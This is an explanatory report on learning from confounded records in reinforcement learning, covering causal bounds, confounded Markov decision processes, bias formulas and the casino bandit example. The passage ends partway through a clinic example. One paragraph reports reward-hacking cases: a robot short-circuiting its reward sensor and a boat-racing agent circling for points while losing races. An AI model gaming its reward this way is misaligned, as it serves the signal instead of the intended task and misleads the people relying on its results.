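# Learning from confounded rewards: causal bounds and reward shaping in reinforcement learning

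## Rewards, policies and hidden causes

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the learner or agent, takes a sequence of actions in an environment. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as possible over time. Often the learner cannot experiment freely and has to work from records of other people's decisions. Suppose doctors gave a drug mostly to patients who looked frail, and the records leave frailty out. Frail patients recover less often whatever they take, so the drug looks worse in the records than it is. The recorded reward is confounded because it mixes the effect of the drug with the effect of frailty, which influenced the doctors' choice.

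Some research on this problem computes causal bounds, which are limits on an action's true effect that hold whatever the hidden variable was. Reward shaping, an older technique, adds terms to the reward to speed up learning, ideally without changing which policy is best. Recent work combines causal bounds with reward shaping.

### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the learner observes a state Sₜ, takes an action Xₜ, receives a reward Yₜ and moves to a new state Sₜ₊₁. Capital letters stand for variables and small letters for their values. Two functions describe the environment: R(s, x) is the average reward for taking action x in state s, and T(s, x, s′) is the probability that the next state is s′. The process is called "Markov" because it assumes that once the current state and action are known, nothing earlier helps to predict what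 comes next.

A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, with π(x | s) the probability of taking x in state s. The learner wants a policy with a high return, which is the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

Yₜ + γYₜ₊₁ + γ²Yₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. Problems with a fixed number of steps often omit the discount.

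Two value functions summarise how good a policy is. V_π(s) is the average return from state s when the learner follows π throughout. Q_π(s, x) is the average return when it takes action x first and follows π afterwards. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy, V∗ and Q∗. Since the return from today equals today's reward plus γ times the return from tomorrow, the best values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

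Q∗(s, x) = R(s, x) + γ Σ_s′ T(s, x, s′) max_x′ Q∗(s′, x′)

V∗(s) is the largest Q∗(s, x) over all actions x, and a best policy takes the action that attains it.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) works through the example of a shop that decides every day whether to order stock. The state S is 1 if the storeroom is full and 0 if it is empty, the action X is 1 for an order and 0 for none, and the reward Y is 1 on a profitable day and 0 otherwise. When the learner chooses the orders itself, the average reward is 0.82 if X equals S and 0.18 if it does not. Ordering is the better action when the storeroom is full because of a handling error, described below, that occurs on nine days out of ten. The better action earns 0.82 in either state, so V∗ is the same in both, and at γ = 0.9 the Bellman equation reduces to V∗ = 0.82 + 0.9V∗, which gives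 V∗ = 8.2. A learner that takes the worse action once and then behaves optimally gets 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56.

With more states the equation rarely simplifies this much, and the usual method is value iteration. It starts with a guess of zero for every value, computes the right-hand side, puts the result back in, and repeats. In the shop, the value of the better action is 0.82 after the first pass and 1.558 after the second, and it approaches 8.2 with further passes.

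### Learning by acting and learning from records

All of this assumes that R and T are known, but in practice a learner has to estimate them. In online learning, the learner chooses its own actions, so it can take action x in state s many times and use the average reward it receives as its estimate of R(s, x).

In offline learning, the learner studies records of states, actions and rewards produced by another decision maker, such as a physician, a human driver or an older program. The rule that decision maker used to choose actions is called the behaviour policy. Many authors call this "off-policy" learning, because the learner evaluates one policy with data from another. Offline learning is useful where trial and error would be expensive or, as with patients, unethical.

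An online learner chooses its actions using the state it observes and perhaps a random number, so it knows what determined them. An offline learner usually lacks this information about the behaviour policy. The Markov decision process defined above doesn't include it either, because R and T describe only what follows an action.

### Seeing and doing

A structural causal model fills that gap. In the definition, due to Judea Pearl, it has four parts: a set of background variables that arise outside the model, a set of variables inside it, one function for each inside variable that fixes its value from other variables, and a probability distribution over the background variables. The action gets a function like everything else. For the shop, Bareinboim and colleagues write

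Xₜ ← Sₜ ⊕ U₁

Yₜ ← Sₜ ⊕ Xₜ ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₃

Sₜ₊₁ ← (Sₜ ∨ Xₜ) ⊕ U₁ ⊕ U₂

The symbol ∨ means "or", and a ⊕ b is 1 when a and b differ and 0 when they agree, so a ⊕ 1 flips a. U₁ is the handling error, equal to 1 with probability 0.9. U₂ (demand) and U₃ (prices) are each 1 with probability 0.1. All three take new, independent values every day, and none of them appears in the shop's records. The manager's orders depend on the handling error, as the first line shows.

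We observe the system by letting these equations run and recording the result. An intervention changes one of the equations. The operation do(x) replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves the other equations and the probabilities of the background variables unchanged. More generally, do(π) replaces the behaviour policy with the policy π.

When the storeroom is empty and there is no order, S = 0 and X = 0. In the records, the first equation implies that U₁ was 0 on any such day, so the second equation reduces to Y = U₃ and the average reward is 0.1. If the learner itself sets X = 0 in an empty storeroom, its choice carries no information about U₁, which is still 1 with probability 0.9. The reward is then U₁ ⊕ U₃, which equals 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

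The observed reward, E[Y | s, x], is the average reward in the records after somebody took action x in state s. The interventional reward, E[Y | s, do(x)], is the average reward when the learner sets the action. R(s, x) in the Bellman equation has to be the interventional reward, because the learner will set the actions. Likewise, T has to give the probabilities of the next state under do(x).

### Hidden confounders and identification

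A hidden confounder is a variable that the learner does not observe and that influences both the behaviour policy's recorded action and the reward or next state. In the shop example, U₁ is a hidden confounder. U₂ and U₃ are also hidden, but they only add noise because the manager's orders do not depend on them.

A variable hidden from the learner can be visible to whoever chose the actions in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a clinic whose physicians choose treatments by the patient's age, while privacy rules keep age out of the learner's data. In an experiment from *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025), the demonstrator plays the video game Pong with the whole screen in view, and the learner studies the same games with the opponent masked.

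Most offline methods rule such cases out by assuming no unobserved confounding, which means in practice that the records can stand in for experiments:

E[Y | s, do(x)] = E[Y | s, x] and P(s′ | s, do(x)) = P(s′ | s, x)

Bareinboim and colleagues give two conditions under which such a substitution is valid. Every variable in the model that influenced the recorded action must be among the states and past actions available to the new policy, and any remaining noise in the action must be independent of the noise in all other variables. A behaviour policy that reads only the recorded state and then rolls a die satisfies both conditions, but the shop manager's policy violates the second.

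The propensity P(x | s), the share of the time the behaviour policy took action x in state s, must also be above zero. Otherwise, the records contain nothing to average for that action in that state. Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Eligibility Traces for Confounding Robust Off-Policy Evaluation*, treat a zero propensity as a separate failure because it can occur without any confounder.

When the assumption fails, more data generally do not make up for it, because the interventional reward may not be identified. Assumptions and data identify a quantity if, with unlimited data, only one value of it remains possible. Suppose a second shop has the same equations for orders and stock but a simpler one for profit, Y ← U₃. In this shop orders do not affect profit, and the interventional reward is 0.1 for every action. Yet its records match those of the first shop in every respect, because substituting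 the manager's rule X = S ⊕ U₁ into the first shop's profit equation also gives Y = U₃. Even with unlimited records, a learner could not tell whether it was in the first shop, where the right order earns 0.82, or in the second, where every order earns the same.

Bareinboim and colleagues prove that the problem in the shop is general. For any environment with this causal structure, there is another with the same observed rewards and transitions but different interventional ones. To tell such environments apart, a learner needs something from outside the records, and *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) lists additional causal assumptions and auxiliary information as options. Measuring the confounder would be the simplest remedy. If the doctors' records had noted frailty, the learner could compute the average recovery on the drug separately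 for frail patients and for the rest, then weight the two averages by how common each group is. This works only if some patients in each group received the drug. In the shop it would fail even if every handling error were logged, because the state and the error together determine the manager's order. For a given state and order, there would be no days from which to compute one of the two averages.

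### The confounded Markov decision process

The model behind most of the later results puts a hidden confounder into every step of a Markov decision process. It seems to go back to a 2016 paper by Zhang and Bareinboim, whom *Off-policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning with Latent Confounders* (2020) credits with it. In the formulation of Li and colleagues, a confounded Markov decision process consists of

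- the sets S, X and Y of possible states, actions and rewards, all of which the records show, with rewards confined to a known interval from a to b;
- the set U of possible values of the hidden noise;
- a transition function f_S, a behaviour function f_X and a reward function f_Y;
- a probability distribution P(U) over the hidden noise.

Each step begins with a new value Uₜ drawn from P(U). The behaviour policy then takes the action Xₜ ← f_X(Sₜ, Uₜ), the reward is Yₜ ← f_Y(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ), and the next state is Sₜ₊₁ ← f_S(Sₜ, Xₜ, Uₜ). Uₜ is an input to all three functions, but the records contain only the states, actions and rewards.

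Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data*, use a version of the definition with a fixed number of steps, in which the functions may change between steps. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) extends the definition to continuous states and actions, as in robotics. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes a similar definition, in which the behaviour policy depends on a hidden Uₜ.

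The model's causal diagram has a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Arrows run from the state to the action, and from both the state and the action to the reward and the next state. By convention, the diagram omits Uₜ and shows its influence as two-headed arrows, one between the action and the reward and one between the action and the next state. Each two-headed arrow represents a hidden common cause.

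An intervention do(π) removes the two-headed arrows, for a simple reason. The behaviour function f_X(s, u) has u among its inputs, while the learner's policy π(x | s) does not. Once π replaces f_X, the hidden noise has no route into the action. It still affects the reward and the next state, but only as ordinary randomness, which averages out:

R(s, x) = E[Y | s, do(x)] = Σ_u f_Y(s, x, u) P(u)

Zhang and Bareinboim illustrate the model with a gridworld, where an agent moves square by square towards a goal and receives a reward of −1 per step. Wind may push the agent one more square in any of four directions, so its next position is its old position plus the action plus the wind. The behaviour policy chooses actions based on the wind. In the top-left corner, when the wind blows south, the agent steps right and lands on the diagonal square, nearer to the centre. A learner that cannot sense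 the wind sees only the step right and the diagonal landing in the records. If it copies the step, the wind may be blowing in another direction and the learner may land elsewhere.

### A fresh draw at every step

The definition assumes that Uₜ is drawn anew at every step, independently of all earlier draws. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) calls such confounders "memoryless". Some versions let the distribution of Uₜ depend on the current state, which changes little as long as Uₜ is independent of the past given that state.

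If Uₜ is fresh, then earlier states, actions and rewards carry no information about it once the learner knows Sₜ. When the learner acts, it therefore faces an ordinary Markov decision process on the observed states. R(s, x) and T(s, x, s′) are well-defined functions, the Bellman equation holds for them, and a policy that depends only on the current state can be optimal. The only difficulty is that the learner cannot determine R and T from the records.

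Suppose instead that U is set once at the start and stays fixed for the whole sequence. A patient who has responded badly to three treatments probably has an unfavourable U, so a policy that uses the patient's history can outperform every policy that ignores it. The observed state no longer satisfies the Markov assumption. The right model is then a partially observable Markov decision process, a much harder problem in which the learner must infer a lasting hidden state from its history.

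Whether the hidden cause U is memoryless or persists between steps depends on the setting being modeled. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) gives two memoryless examples, an accident during treatment and a supply shock that moves the price of oil. Frailty, the example at the start, does not obviously qualify, since a patient who is frail this week will be frail next week. The assumptions of *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* cover frailty only if the recorded state contains proxies, such as age, other illnesses and recent laboratory results, that are good enough to account for the part that persists. The distinction does not matter for a single decision, because there is no second step for U to persist into.

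The assumption can be partly checked. *Off-Policy Confidence Interval Estimation with Confounded Markov Decision Process* (2022) suggests testing whether the recorded states satisfy the Markov assumption and, if they don't, merging several consecutive steps into one larger state and testing again. If the test still rejects after many steps are merged, the confounder probably has a long memory. However, *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (2022) found that its bounds without the fresh-draw assumption were too conservative for practical use, even with confounding at only one time step. It also warned that the assumption is unreasonable in some settings, "especially medical ones".

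## How a hidden variable distorts the recorded reward

In the shop's records, every action has an average reward of 0.1, although the right order earns 0.82 and the wrong one 0.18. To calculate the size of such errors, we write Y_x for the reward that action x would have given on a particular occasion, whether or not anybody took x then. A patient who went without the drug still has a Y_x for the drug, but nobody observes it.

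A learner that always takes x receives Y_x on every occasion, so E[Y | do(x)] = E[Y_x]. On the occasions when the behaviour policy took x, the recorded reward is also Y_x. *Probabilities of Causation* (2013) calls this the consistency condition, and it implies that E[Y | x] = E[Y_x | X = x]. The average of Y_x over all occasions is a weighted average of two groups, the occasions when the policy took x and the rest:

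E[Y | do(x)] = P(x) · E[Y_x | X = x] + P(X ≠ x) · E[Y_x | X ≠ x]

Subtracting this from E[Y | x], and replacing P(x) with 1 − P(X ≠ x), gives the bias:

E[Y | x] − E[Y | do(x)] = P(X ≠ x) · (E[Y_x | X = x] − E[Y_x | X ≠ x])

If there are several states, the formula holds within each one.

The first factor, P(X ≠ x), is the share of records in which the behaviour policy took an action other than x. The learner can count these records. If the policy always took x, the share is zero and so is the bias.

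The factor in brackets compares the reward from x when the policy chose it with the reward x would have given the rest of the time. It is zero if the choice had nothing to do with Y_x, for instance because the policy chose at random. Otherwise it can be positive or negative. It is negative when doctors give a drug mostly to frail patients or, as in an example from Jung's *Proximal Balancing for Causal Effect Estimation under Unmeasured Confounding* (2026), an aggressive therapy mostly to the severely ill. It may be positive in the treatment of sepsis in intensive care. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that undiagnosed heart failure can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. If the patients who got antibiotics promptly were healthier to begin with, prompt treatment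 looks better in the records than it is.

The learner can't compute the gap, because E[Y_x | X ≠ x] is an average of rewards that nobody received.

In the shop, the gap is −0.8 for both actions, because the manager takes each action only on days when its average reward is 0.1, and its average reward would have been 0.9 on the other days. The manager takes the better action on one day in ten and the worse action on the other nine, so the bias is 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72 for the better action and 0.1 × −0.8 = −0.08 for the worse one. The records understate the better action's reward by nine times as much as the worse action's, and both actions have the same recorded average of 0.1.

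A learner choosing between two actions can tolerate bias if both actions have the same amount of it. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) expresses this as an identity in which the observed difference between two actions equals the causal difference plus the difference between their "experimental spurious effects", the paper's term for the bias with the sign reversed.

Unequal biases can reverse a ranking. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a learner compares two treatments without seeing the patients' ages, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Physicians give treatment 0 to everyone aged 0.8 or over and treatment 1 to everyone else. Patients younger than 0.4 recover under treatment 0. The cut-off for treatment 1 is lower by some constant, say 0.1, so treatment 0 would cure 40% of all patients and treatment 1 only 30%. In the records, treatment 0 cures nobody, because only the oldest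 patients received it, and treatment 1 cures 37.5% of the patients who received it.

### A two-action example

In the following example, which later sections reuse, a hidden variable U is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each round. The actor who produced the records sees U and picks the action X = U 90% of the time and the other action otherwise. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 if U = 1 and 0 if U = 0. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.6. The learner sees the actions and rewards but not U.

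| U (hidden) | Recorded action | Share of rounds | Recorded reward | What action 1 would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 45% | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5% | 0.6 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 45% | 0.6 | 0 |

The actor took action 1 in half of the rounds and received a reward in nine out of ten of those, so the average recorded reward for action 1 is 0.9, compared with 0.6 for action 0. A learner that chooses the action with the higher recorded average will always take action 1. Because it cannot observe U, it will receive 0.5 on average (the mean of the last column), which is less than it would have received from action 0.

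Action 1 has an average reward of 0.9 in the rounds where the actor chose it and would have averaged 0.1 in the others, a difference of 0.8. The actor chose something else half of the time, so the bias formula gives 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is the difference between the recorded average of 0.9 and the true average of 0.5. Action 0 has no bias because U does not affect its reward.

The actor earns 0.75 per round on average, 0.9 half of the time and 0.6 the other half. A learner that copied the actor's frequencies, taking each action half of the time, would earn only 0.55. The actor does better because it knows when to take action 1, which the frequencies don't show.

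A different statistical method would not correct the learner's estimate. One common method fits a model that predicts the reward from the action. Another, importance sampling, weights each recorded reward by how much more often the new policy would take that action than the behaviour policy did. For a policy that always takes action 1, each round with action 1 gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 and the other rounds get a weight of zero. The weighted average is 2 × 0.45 = 0.9, the same wrong answer. Namkoong and colleagues note that neither method can correct for an unobserved confounder.

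### Why more records do not help

As with the two shops, a second model fits the same records. In it, the actor chooses between the actions by flipping a fair coin. Action 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, independently of the coin, and action 0 gives 0.6 as before. The records again show each action in half of the rounds, with action 1 giving a reward of 1 nine times out of ten, but in this model the rewards are not confounded and the true expected reward of action 1 is 0.9.

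A learner with only these records has to make the same choice in both models. It loses 0.1 per round in the first model if it takes action 1, or 0.3 per round in the second if it takes action 0. The models differ only in the reward action 1 would have given in the rounds where the actor took action 0, which is 0.1 in the first and 0.9 in the second. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, any other value in that range fits the records equally well. A later section derives the resulting limits.

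More data can make matters worse by making the wrong number look reliable. The standard error of action 1's average reward is 0.03 after 100 recorded rounds and 0.003 after 10,000. With 10,000 rounds, the usual confidence interval is a narrow band around 0.9, far from the true 0.5. The interval measures only how much the average would vary between samples from the same confounded source. *Delphic Offline Reinforcement Learning under Nonidentifiable Hidden Confounding* (2023) therefore classifies confounding as a structural bias, separate from estimation error.

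### How the error grows over many steps

When decisions follow one another, the errors add up. Suppose the two-action game repeats forever with a discount factor of 0.9, and U is drawn anew each round. Each value is then ten times the reward per round, so the value of always taking action 1 is 9 according to the records but actually 5, while always taking action 0 would earn 6. In the shop, plugging the observed rewards into the Bellman equation gives a maximum total reward of 1 for any policy, although the best policy earns 8.2.

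Confounding also distorts the transitions. The bias formula still applies if Y_x is 1 when action x would have led to a particular next state and 0 otherwise. When the shop's storeroom is empty and the manager orders nothing, it is full the next day in 10% of the records, compared with 82% of the time when the learner orders nothing in the same state. A wrong transition probability can do more damage than a wrong reward, because the value of the next state includes every reward that comes after it.

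Li and colleagues give the example of a robot that walks down a hallway with small or big steps. When the robot is off balance, a hidden variable determines which step size will steady it. Under the best policy that cannot see this variable, the robot's value at the start of the hallway is 5.0 if it is off balance and 5.5 if it is steady. Standard offline methods estimate a value of 10 in both conditions when applied to the records of a competent demonstrator, who always picks the right step when off balance. When applied to the records of an incompetent demonstrator, who always picks the wrong one, they estimate −23 off balance and −42 steady. Only the demonstrator's use of the hidden variable differs between the two cases.

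How fast does the error grow with the number of steps H? *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* answers with a pair of environments in which a hidden condition, drawn anew at each step, is either good or bad. There are two states, one of which pays 1 per step and the other nothing, and action 1 leads to the paying state only when the condition is good. One version of the pair looks like this:

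- In the first environment the condition is good 60% of the time, and the behaviour policy takes action 1 in 40% of the good steps and 60% of the bad ones.
- In the second environment the condition is good 40% of the time, and the behaviour policy takes action 1 in 60% of the good steps and 40% of the bad ones.

In both environments, action 1 leads to the rewarded state in 24% of all recorded steps and to the other state in another 24%. The records for action 2 also match by construction. A learner therefore sees action 1 succeed half the time in either environment. If it always takes action 1, it will succeed 60% of the time in the first environment and 40% in the second, for a total reward over 50 steps of 30 or 20, respectively. Any estimate of this total from the records must be wrong by at least 5 in one of the two environments. In general, if the condition is good with probability ½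 + ε in one environment and ½ − ε in the other, the values over H steps differ by 2εH.

The same paper also bounds the error of fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method that estimates a policy's value by working backwards from the last step. If the hidden condition is drawn afresh at every step and changes the odds of an action by a factor of at most 1 + ε, where ε is small, the error over H steps is at most of order εH². This is because each step can have a transition error of about ε, and each transition error can distort the estimate of up to H steps' worth of later reward.

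A hidden variable that never changes can do more harm. In an example from Namkoong and colleagues, U is 0 or 1 with equal probability and keeps its value for a whole sequence of T actions. The final reward equals U whatever the actions were, so every policy earns 0.5 on average. The behaviour policy slightly favours action 1 when U = 1 and action 0 when U = 0. Suppose it takes action 1 in 55% of steps when U = 1 and in 45% when U = 0, so the odds of action 1 are about 1.5 times as high when U = 1.

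To evaluate the policy "always take action 1", importance sampling relies on the recorded sequences that consist entirely of action 1. The odds that such a sequence came from U = 1 grow exponentially with its length, so the policy's estimated value rises from 0.55 for one step to 0.88 for ten and 0.98 for twenty. The estimate for "always take action 0" falls to 0.12 for ten steps and 0.02 for twenty. A learner would therefore see a large advantage for action 1, even though the actions have no effect.

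Namkoong and colleagues conclude from this that even small confounding at every decision can heavily bias the evaluation of a policy, and that such evaluations are almost always open to question. They then develop bounds for the milder case in which only one decision is confounded. However, their example depends on U persisting, so it falls outside the confounded Markov decision process, where U is drawn afresh at each step. With fresh draws, slight confounding still produces errors that grow with the horizon, but at most on the order of εH² rather than exponentially.

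### Noise, missing actions and corrupted rewards

Several other problems can also make recorded rewards misleading, and they call for different remedies.

Random noise makes single rewards unreliable but leaves their average correct. In the second model above, action 1 fails one time in ten for no reason connected to the actor's choice, and a learner that averages enough rounds gets the right answer. The reward in the first model looks just as noisy, and a learner cannot tell from the records whether the noise also influenced the actor.

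A learner can detect a low or zero propensity by counting the records, but it cannot detect confounding this way. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* describes the usual response to low propensity, which is to choose policies by a cautious lower estimate of their value instead of the best guess. The gap between the two estimates is wide for rare actions and shrinks as records accumulate. This caution offers no protection in the two-action example, where the actor took action 1 in half of the rounds. With enough data, the gap nearly disappears and the cautious estimate for action 1 settles near 0.9.

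Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, observes that most research on offline reinforcement learning deals with policies that lead the agent away from the states and actions in its data, and that hidden confounders have received less study. In one of Shao's examples, a learner sets airline ticket prices. Prices and sales both rise in the holiday season, so the learner may conclude that higher prices increase sales. The data could support that conclusion even if they included thousands of sales at every price.

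With a corrupted reward, the reward signal itself is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. It also describes an agent in a boat-racing game that collected high rewards by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. To model such cases, the paper adds a corruption function to the Markov decision process. This function takes the state and the true reward and returns the reward that the agent receives, which the paper calls the "observed reward". In this report, that term means an average over the records, which can mislead even when every entry is accurate. In the two-action example, for example, the actor really did receive 1 in nine out of ten rounds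 of action 1.

In both problems, though, the same data can fit two worlds that call for opposite behaviour, as with the two models above. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every true reward function and every kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee good results. An agent's regret is how much less true reward it gets than the best policy for its environment. Any agent's worst-case regret across environments is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r, and the corruption changes so that the agent receives the same signals. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, so the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other.

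A learner with confounded records can correct them by trying the actions itself. This doesn't work for the robot, which gets the maximum reading every time it stands in the shower, so its own trials only reinforce the mistake.

### A learner that sets its own actions

Suppose the learner in the two-action example picks its actions by flipping a coin. Then U is 1 in half of the rounds with action 1 and half of the rounds with action 0, so the gap in the bias formula is zero and the average reward for action 1 settles at 0.5. Both results hold for any rule that depends only on the observed state.

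A couple of dozen trials are enough to tell whether action 1 is worth 0.5 or 0.9, and so which of the two models is right. It takes longer to tell that action 1, at 0.5, is worth less than the other action, at 0.6. After 100 trials the standard error is still 0.05, half the difference between the two actions, and a confident answer needs several hundred trials. That may be too many when each trial involves a patient or a car on the road.

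The learner cannot find out what U is in the current round, no matter how many trials it runs. The best it can do is take action 0 every time and earn 0.6. The recorded actor earns 0.75, and someone who saw U and always acted on it would earn 0.8. The learner's estimates are now correct, but it still earns less than the actor because it lacks information the actor had.

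## When the agent's own inclination carries hidden information

In the two-action example, the actor saw U. A hidden variable can also influence people who are unaware of it. For example, a doctor may prescribe differently because of a patient's mood without thinking about mood. The doctor can't base a decision on U directly, but can notice which treatment they are about to prescribe. This inclination, the action an agent would take if nothing interrupted it, depends on U and is therefore evidence about it.

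### The greedy casino

*Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) gives the standard example. A bandit problem is a decision problem without changing states, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and tries to find the most rewarding. In this example, the actions are playing one of two slot machines, M1 or M2. Half of the gamblers are drunk, and the machines blink half of the time. Whether a gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking together determine which machine the gambler is drawn to. The gamblers don't know this, but the casino does, and it has built machines that detect whether a gambler is drunk and adjust the chance of winning.

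| Gambler | Lights | Inclination | Chance of winning on M1 | Chance of winning on M2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 20% | 40% |

Gamblers who follow their inclination win 10% of the time when sober and 20% when drunk, which averages 15% on each machine. The law requires a win rate of at least 30%. An inspector assigns gamblers to machines at random, which gives each machine's average win rate across all gamblers. Both machines average exactly 30%, so the casino passes.

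A standard bandit algorithm repeats the inspector's experiment. It correctly estimates 30% for each machine, so it has no basis for choosing between them. More trials don't help because the machines are tied.

Suppose a gambler always plays the machine they are not drawn to. Their win rates in the four rows are 50%, 50%, 40% and 40%, an average of 45%, which is three times the rate for ordinary gamblers. This is the highest average possible, because the gambler plays the better machine in every row, even without knowing anything about drink or lights.

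### The regret decision criterion

A standard bandit algorithm looks for the action a with the highest E[Y | do(a)]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose conditioning on the inclination x as well:

argmax_a E[Y_a | X = x]

They call this rule the regret decision criterion. It uses the average reward that the agent would receive from action a when it is inclined towards x. When a and x are the same action, this equals the recorded average, E[Y | x], by the consistency condition. When they differ, it is the average in the bias formula that the learner could not compute.

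An agent that is still making decisions can measure E[Y_a | X = x], the expected reward of action a given inclination x. Just before acting, it notes its inclination, then takes a random action and records the reward with both the inclination and the action. Among rounds with the same inclination, the random action is independent of the hidden confounder U, so the average reward for action a converges to this value. An ordinary experiment also randomises the action but doesn't record the inclination, so it loses the information the inclination carries about U.

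With two actions, we can take a shortcut that doesn't require recording inclinations. If we know E[Y | do(a)] from an experiment and E[Y | a] from the records, we can solve for the one remaining unknown in the weighted average behind the bias formula. For either machine in the casino, this gives (0.30 − 0.5 × 0.15) / 0.5 = 0.45. The calculation needs both the inspector's data and the observations from the casino floor.

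### What "optimal" means

The best policy that ignores the inclination can never beat the best policy that uses it:

max_a E[Y | do(a)] = max_a Σ_x P(x) E[Y_a | x] ≤ Σ_x P(x) max_a E[Y_a | x]

On the left side, the agent must take the same action whatever its inclination, while on the right it can choose a different action for each inclination. The two sides are equal if the same action is best for every inclination, which is always true when there is no confounding.

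The optimal values in the earlier examples are therefore higher than we calculated if the learner can find out what the original decision maker intends. In the two-action example, the best policy follows the actor's inclination and earns 0.75 instead of 0.6. In the shop, the best policy does the opposite of what the manager intends and earns 0.9 per day instead of 0.82, which raises the long-run value from 8.2 to 9. The value of 8.2 was optimal only among policies that depend on the stock alone.

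*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) argues that probabilities estimated from an agent's own interaction with its environment are already causal. The casino example is consistent with this. The bandit algorithm's 30% estimates are causal and correct, but they are averages over all gamblers, and the gambler needs estimates for people with a particular inclination.

Sometimes an agent can benefit from an inclination without knowing what it is. *Structural Causal Bandits* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2018) describes a system in which U is a fair coin, the natural action is always 1 − U, and the reward is 1 when the action differs from U. If nobody interferes, the reward is always 1. Setting the action to either value earns 0.5 on average. Leaving the system alone is therefore the best option here, although it is the worst in the casino example. A learner that may only choose between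 the two settings will never find this option.

### Causal Thompson Sampling

Thompson sampling is a common bandit algorithm. For each action, it keeps a probability distribution over the possible win rates, based on the wins and losses so far. In every round, it draws one number from each distribution and plays the action with the highest draw. Actions with few trials have wide distributions, so they sometimes produce the highest draw and get played again.

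Causal Thompson Sampling, the version in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, keeps a separate distribution for each pair of inclination and action. It works as follows:

1. Before play begins, records of other gamblers supply the estimates for the pairs in which the action matches the inclination.
2. In each round, the algorithm notes the inclination and compares the estimated win rates for following and opposing it.
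3. It draws a number for each machine and multiplies the draw for the worse-looking machine by one minus the difference between the two estimates. This makes the better-looking machine more likely to win the comparison.
4. It plays the machine with the higher result and updates the estimate for that pair.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* notes that the algorithm learns the remaining pairs by playing rather than filling them in with the algebraic shortcut.

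The simulations ran for 1,000 rounds and were repeated 1,000 times. They measured regret, here the total shortfall compared with a player who knows whether the gambler is drunk and whether the lights are blinking. One competing method was ordinary Thompson sampling. Another treated the inclination as an observed variable but did not use the records.

| Algorithm | Regret in the greedy casino | Regret in "Paradoxical Switching" |
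|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | 150.47 | 83.56 |
| Thompson sampling with the inclination | 11.03 | 13.39 |
| Causal Thompson Sampling | 0.94 | 4.71 |

A coin flip would produce the first number, since a gambler who wins 30% of the time instead of 45% loses 0.15 per round. Most of the improvement comes from noting the inclination. The records and the weighting of the draws account for the rest.

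In "Paradoxical Switching", the payouts are different. M1 has the higher win rate in the records, at 40% against 15%, but M2 has the higher rate in a randomised experiment, at 37.5% against 35%. Gamblers drawn to M1 would win 60% of the time on M2, and gamblers drawn to M2 would win 30% of the time on M1, so both groups should switch.

### More than two actions

With more than two machines, "go against your inclination" doesn't tell a player which machine to choose. *Counterfactual Data-Fusion for Online Reinforcement Learners* (Forney, Pearl and Bareinboim, 2017) expands the casino to four machines. Gamblers win 20% of the time on the machine they are drawn to and 40% of the time on one chosen at random. For each inclination, the other three machines pay out 30%, 50% and 60% of the time, and a player has to learn which machine has which rate.

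With four equally common inclinations, the algebraic shortcut no longer gives the answer. A machine's overall win rate of 40% is the average of one known rate, 20%, and three unknown ones. The three must add up to 140%, but the data so far don't determine the individual rates. The paper proves that randomising within each inclination still works for any number of actions.

During learning, once the player has estimated two of the three unknowns for a machine, the equation gives an estimate of the third, even if the player has rarely tried that combination of machine and inclination. A second formula gives another estimate by comparing different machines under the same inclination. The algorithm averages these two indirect estimates with the direct one from its own trials, giving more weight to those that vary less. Over 3,000 rounds, its regret was 42.23, compared with 65.04 for a version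 that used the inclination and the observational records but not the experimental data. In a four-machine version of "Paradoxical Switching", regret fell from 64.70 to 36.91.

### Decisions over many steps

*Markov Decision Processes with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2016) applies the idea to a clinic that a patient visits regularly. The state is the patient's corticosteroid level (low or high), and the action is whether to give a drug. The physician's choice also depends on the patient's mood and wealth, which take new random values at every visit and do not appear in the records.

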